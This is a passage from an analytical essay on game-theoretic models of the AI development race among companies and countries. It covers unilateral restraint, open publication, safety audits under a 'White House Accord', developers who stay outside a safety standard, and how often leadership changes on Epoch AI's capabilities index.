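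If one of the three companies cut its research to 0.06 percent, the other two would slow only from 50 to 35 percent. The risk would fall from 75 to 57 percent, about 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves. This partly supports Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, since the rivals do slow down, but one company's restraint lowers the risk much less than a rule that binds all three.

Gan derives an exact condition for how rivals respond when one company slows down slightly. They slow down too if the prize is more than $N(N-2)$ times the rest of one company's stake, and speed up if it is less. The first company's slowdown improves its rivals' chances of winning, so they have more to lose in a catastrophe, but in a crowded race it also makes each month of head start more valuable to them.

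| Companies | How large the prize must be for rivals to slow down, relative to the rest of one company's stake |
|---|---|
| 2 | Any size |
| 3 | More than 3 times |
| 4 | More than 8 times |
| 6 | More than 24 times |

When one of two companies shows a little restraint, the other always shows some in return, but with six companies this happens only if the prize is far larger than everything else a company has. A two-player model can therefore overstate how much one company's caution would spread among several companies.

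### Open publication and the White House Accord

Open publication is the other policy, besides a common rule, that slows the race in Gan's model. If every company publishes its capability findings immediately, all of them work from the same frontier and none can get ahead, so the contest disappears. Each company's research also speeds up all the others and adds to the danger at every company. Each company therefore weighs the full hazard against its own impatience, as the industry would under a common rule, and total research falls to the same 0.06 percent.

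Gan lists three ways real publication falls short of this ideal. A company that delays publication has a head start until it publishes. Keeping research private restores a company's reason to hurry. Published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The model also leaves out the cost of doing research that everyone else can use for free. Stafford and colleagues are more worried about openness, because it could make incapable laggards capable, and a developer with a temporary lead might take more risks to exploit it before others catch up.

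Gan concludes that the White House Accord will not slow the race, because it provides for safety audits but leaves each company free to choose its speed. An audit does not reduce what a company gains by hurrying. Audits could still make the companies safer. If they led every company to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety instead of 5 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. The companies would lose part of this benefit by raising research from 50 to 75 percent, a form of risk compensation. With the same share of computing power used for safety and a common rule on speed, the risk would be about 4 percent.

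This result is about incentives, and Gan does not model how well the audits work. If an auditor found a serious fault and persuaded a company to postpone a release, that would slow the company in a way the model does not include.

### When some developers stay outside

Any real standard is likely to leave out some companies. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Accord has xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia in place of Amazon and Microsoft. No Chinese developer belongs to either.

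In an invented example, each of six developers has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, and joining the safety standard lowers that chance to 1 percent. If no disaster happens, a developer outside the standard is one and a half times as likely to win the race as a member.

| Members | Total risk of disaster | Members prefer the standard to no standard | A member prefers staying to leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
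| 6 | 5.9% | At any enmity | If enmity is below 0.42 |
| 5 | 9.7% | At any enmity | If enmity is below 0.44 |
| 4 | 13.3% | At any enmity | If enmity is below 0.45 |
| 2 | 20.2% | If enmity is below 0.74 | If enmity is below 0.48 |

If one of the six companies stays outside the standard, the risk rises from 5.9 to 9.7 percent, still far below the 26.5 percent without a standard. The five members are better off than if nobody had joined, even though the outsider gets most of the same safety and a better chance of winning. A member with an enmity above 0.44 would do even better by leaving, but the temptation is about the same when all six belong. The standard needs a penalty in both cases, but the penalty can be small. With five members and an enmity of 0.6, an expected penalty of 0.014 would keep each of them in.

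Outsiders do more damage in a decisive race. If an outsider were six times as likely to win as a member, five members would all prefer no standard when enmity is above 0.81, and each would want to leave when it is above 0.13. The example also assumes that outsiders never change their behavior. If only the most advanced system is dangerous, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, an outsider that is far behind adds no risk, but the members' restraint lets it catch up.

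How members respond to outsiders also matters. *To regulate or not* (2019) extends the evolutionary race model to several teams and includes a conditionally safe strategy. A team following it starts out safe and stays safe only if everyone in its group was safe in the previous round. If every team follows this strategy, they all stay safe, but a single team that always ignores safety makes the others unsafe from the second round on. Anthropic's commitment to match its competitors' safety has a similar weakness, because one careless competitor can release Anthropic from it.

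A standard can instead protect its members from being the only ones to comply. In the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues analyze, the promise to donate profits takes effect only if every competitor has signed, so a company risks nothing by signing early. It should sign if it prefers everyone joining to nobody joining. Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from joining when the competition is most dangerous. But one refusal blocks the agreement. In the example above, a standard that took effect with four members out of six would still leave those four better off, so requiring everyone to join may be too strict.

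Members could also make it less profitable to stay outside. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) proposes that democracies admit AI services to their markets only if the developer meets verifiable safety standards. A trailing developer that needs foreign customers would then lose sales if it failed to meet them. The threat of lost sales is weaker against a military program or a developer that gives its models away. The paper acknowledges that freely available models have already put considerable power to do harm beyond anyone's control.

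### How well two players fit the facts

The simplest two-player models have a leader and a laggard, who may have one chance to overtake the leader. The lead in the AI industry changes more often. Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many tests of language models into a single Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, and the longest lead since then lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The count runs to the middle of 2026, since Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) presented it on July 8.

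The seven-week figure exaggerates how often companies overtake one another, because it counts every new leading model, even one that replaces a model from the same company. A later Epoch AI table of record-setting reasoning models begins with four changes of lead, and in two of them OpenAI replaced its own model. In the other two, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro passed OpenAI's o1 at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 took the lead back 16 days later. Both of these changes are uncertain, because the models' ranges of plausible scores overlap. The index also covers only systems that outsiders can test, so a company may be further ahead or further behind with its internal models.

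Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models by an average of four months in early 2026, and by 8 points on the index. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year since September 2024, 8 points is nearly seven months of progress, so the lag may be longer than four months if progress has been uneven. A company that delays its next model by six weeks gives up about a third of a four-month lead over open-weight competitors, or less than a quarter of a seven-month lead.

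The companies also compete within a larger race between countries. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and another between two superpowers.

| Assumption of the simplest two-player models | Evidence | Consequence for the trailing developer |
|---|---|---|
| The roles are stable, and the laggard has few chances to catch up | The top model changed 17 times from February 2024 to mid-2026 | It can expect another chance, so it has less reason to stake everything on one release, but it faces the choice more often |
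| Only one developer wins | Several companies earn large revenues at once, and a company that lost the lead regained it within weeks | Losing costs it less, unless some future system gives a decisive lead |
| Everyone who matters is a player | Open-weight models were about four months behind in early 2026 | It may be outside any standard that the leaders accept, and close enough to benefit when they slow down |
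| Rivals are either companies or states | Companies compete within a rivalry between the United States and China | Its own government may want it to hurry, even if the companies at home agree to wait |

The second row matters most for the prediction that trailing developers gamble. Current competition looks different from the winner-take-all race that Tan describes, but that doesn't rule out such a race, because Tan's assumption is about a system that nobody has built. A company that expects such a system may act as if the race had one winner, even while its rivals earn billions.

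### Two blocs or six companies

There is still a good case for two-player models. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, treats the United States and China as the two primary actors, and Fudenberg and Koh think their results for two firms might also apply to those countries. Stafford and colleagues report that both their main results hold with more than two players. In Armstrong and colleagues' race with public information, the leader needs to consider only its nearest rival.

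The enmity between blocs may also outweigh the enmity within them. Suppose three companies in each of two countries are evenly matched, and each company has an enmity of 0.2 toward the two others at home and 0.6 toward the three abroad. If all six wait, a company's expected loss is $\frac{2}{6}\times0.2+\frac{3}{6}\times0.6$, or about 0.37, of which 0.30 comes from the foreign companies. The early release from the start of this section, with its 5 percent risk of disaster, is worthwhile if waiting has an expected loss above 0.25. A model with only two blocs puts that loss at $0.6/2=0.30$, so it also predicts that early release is worthwhile and accounts for most of the loss in the six-company model.

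If enmity between the countries is 0.4, however, the two-bloc model gives an expected loss of 0.20 and predicts that both sides will wait. But rivals at home raise the loss to about 0.27 for each of the six companies, which is enough to make the early release worthwhile.

Treating each country as one player is more accurate when its government can make its companies act together. A rule that bound the three companies in one country to a common pace would remove most of the 0.07, since none of them could lose to another by being careful. They could still lose to companies abroad, or to any developer at home that the rule didn't cover.
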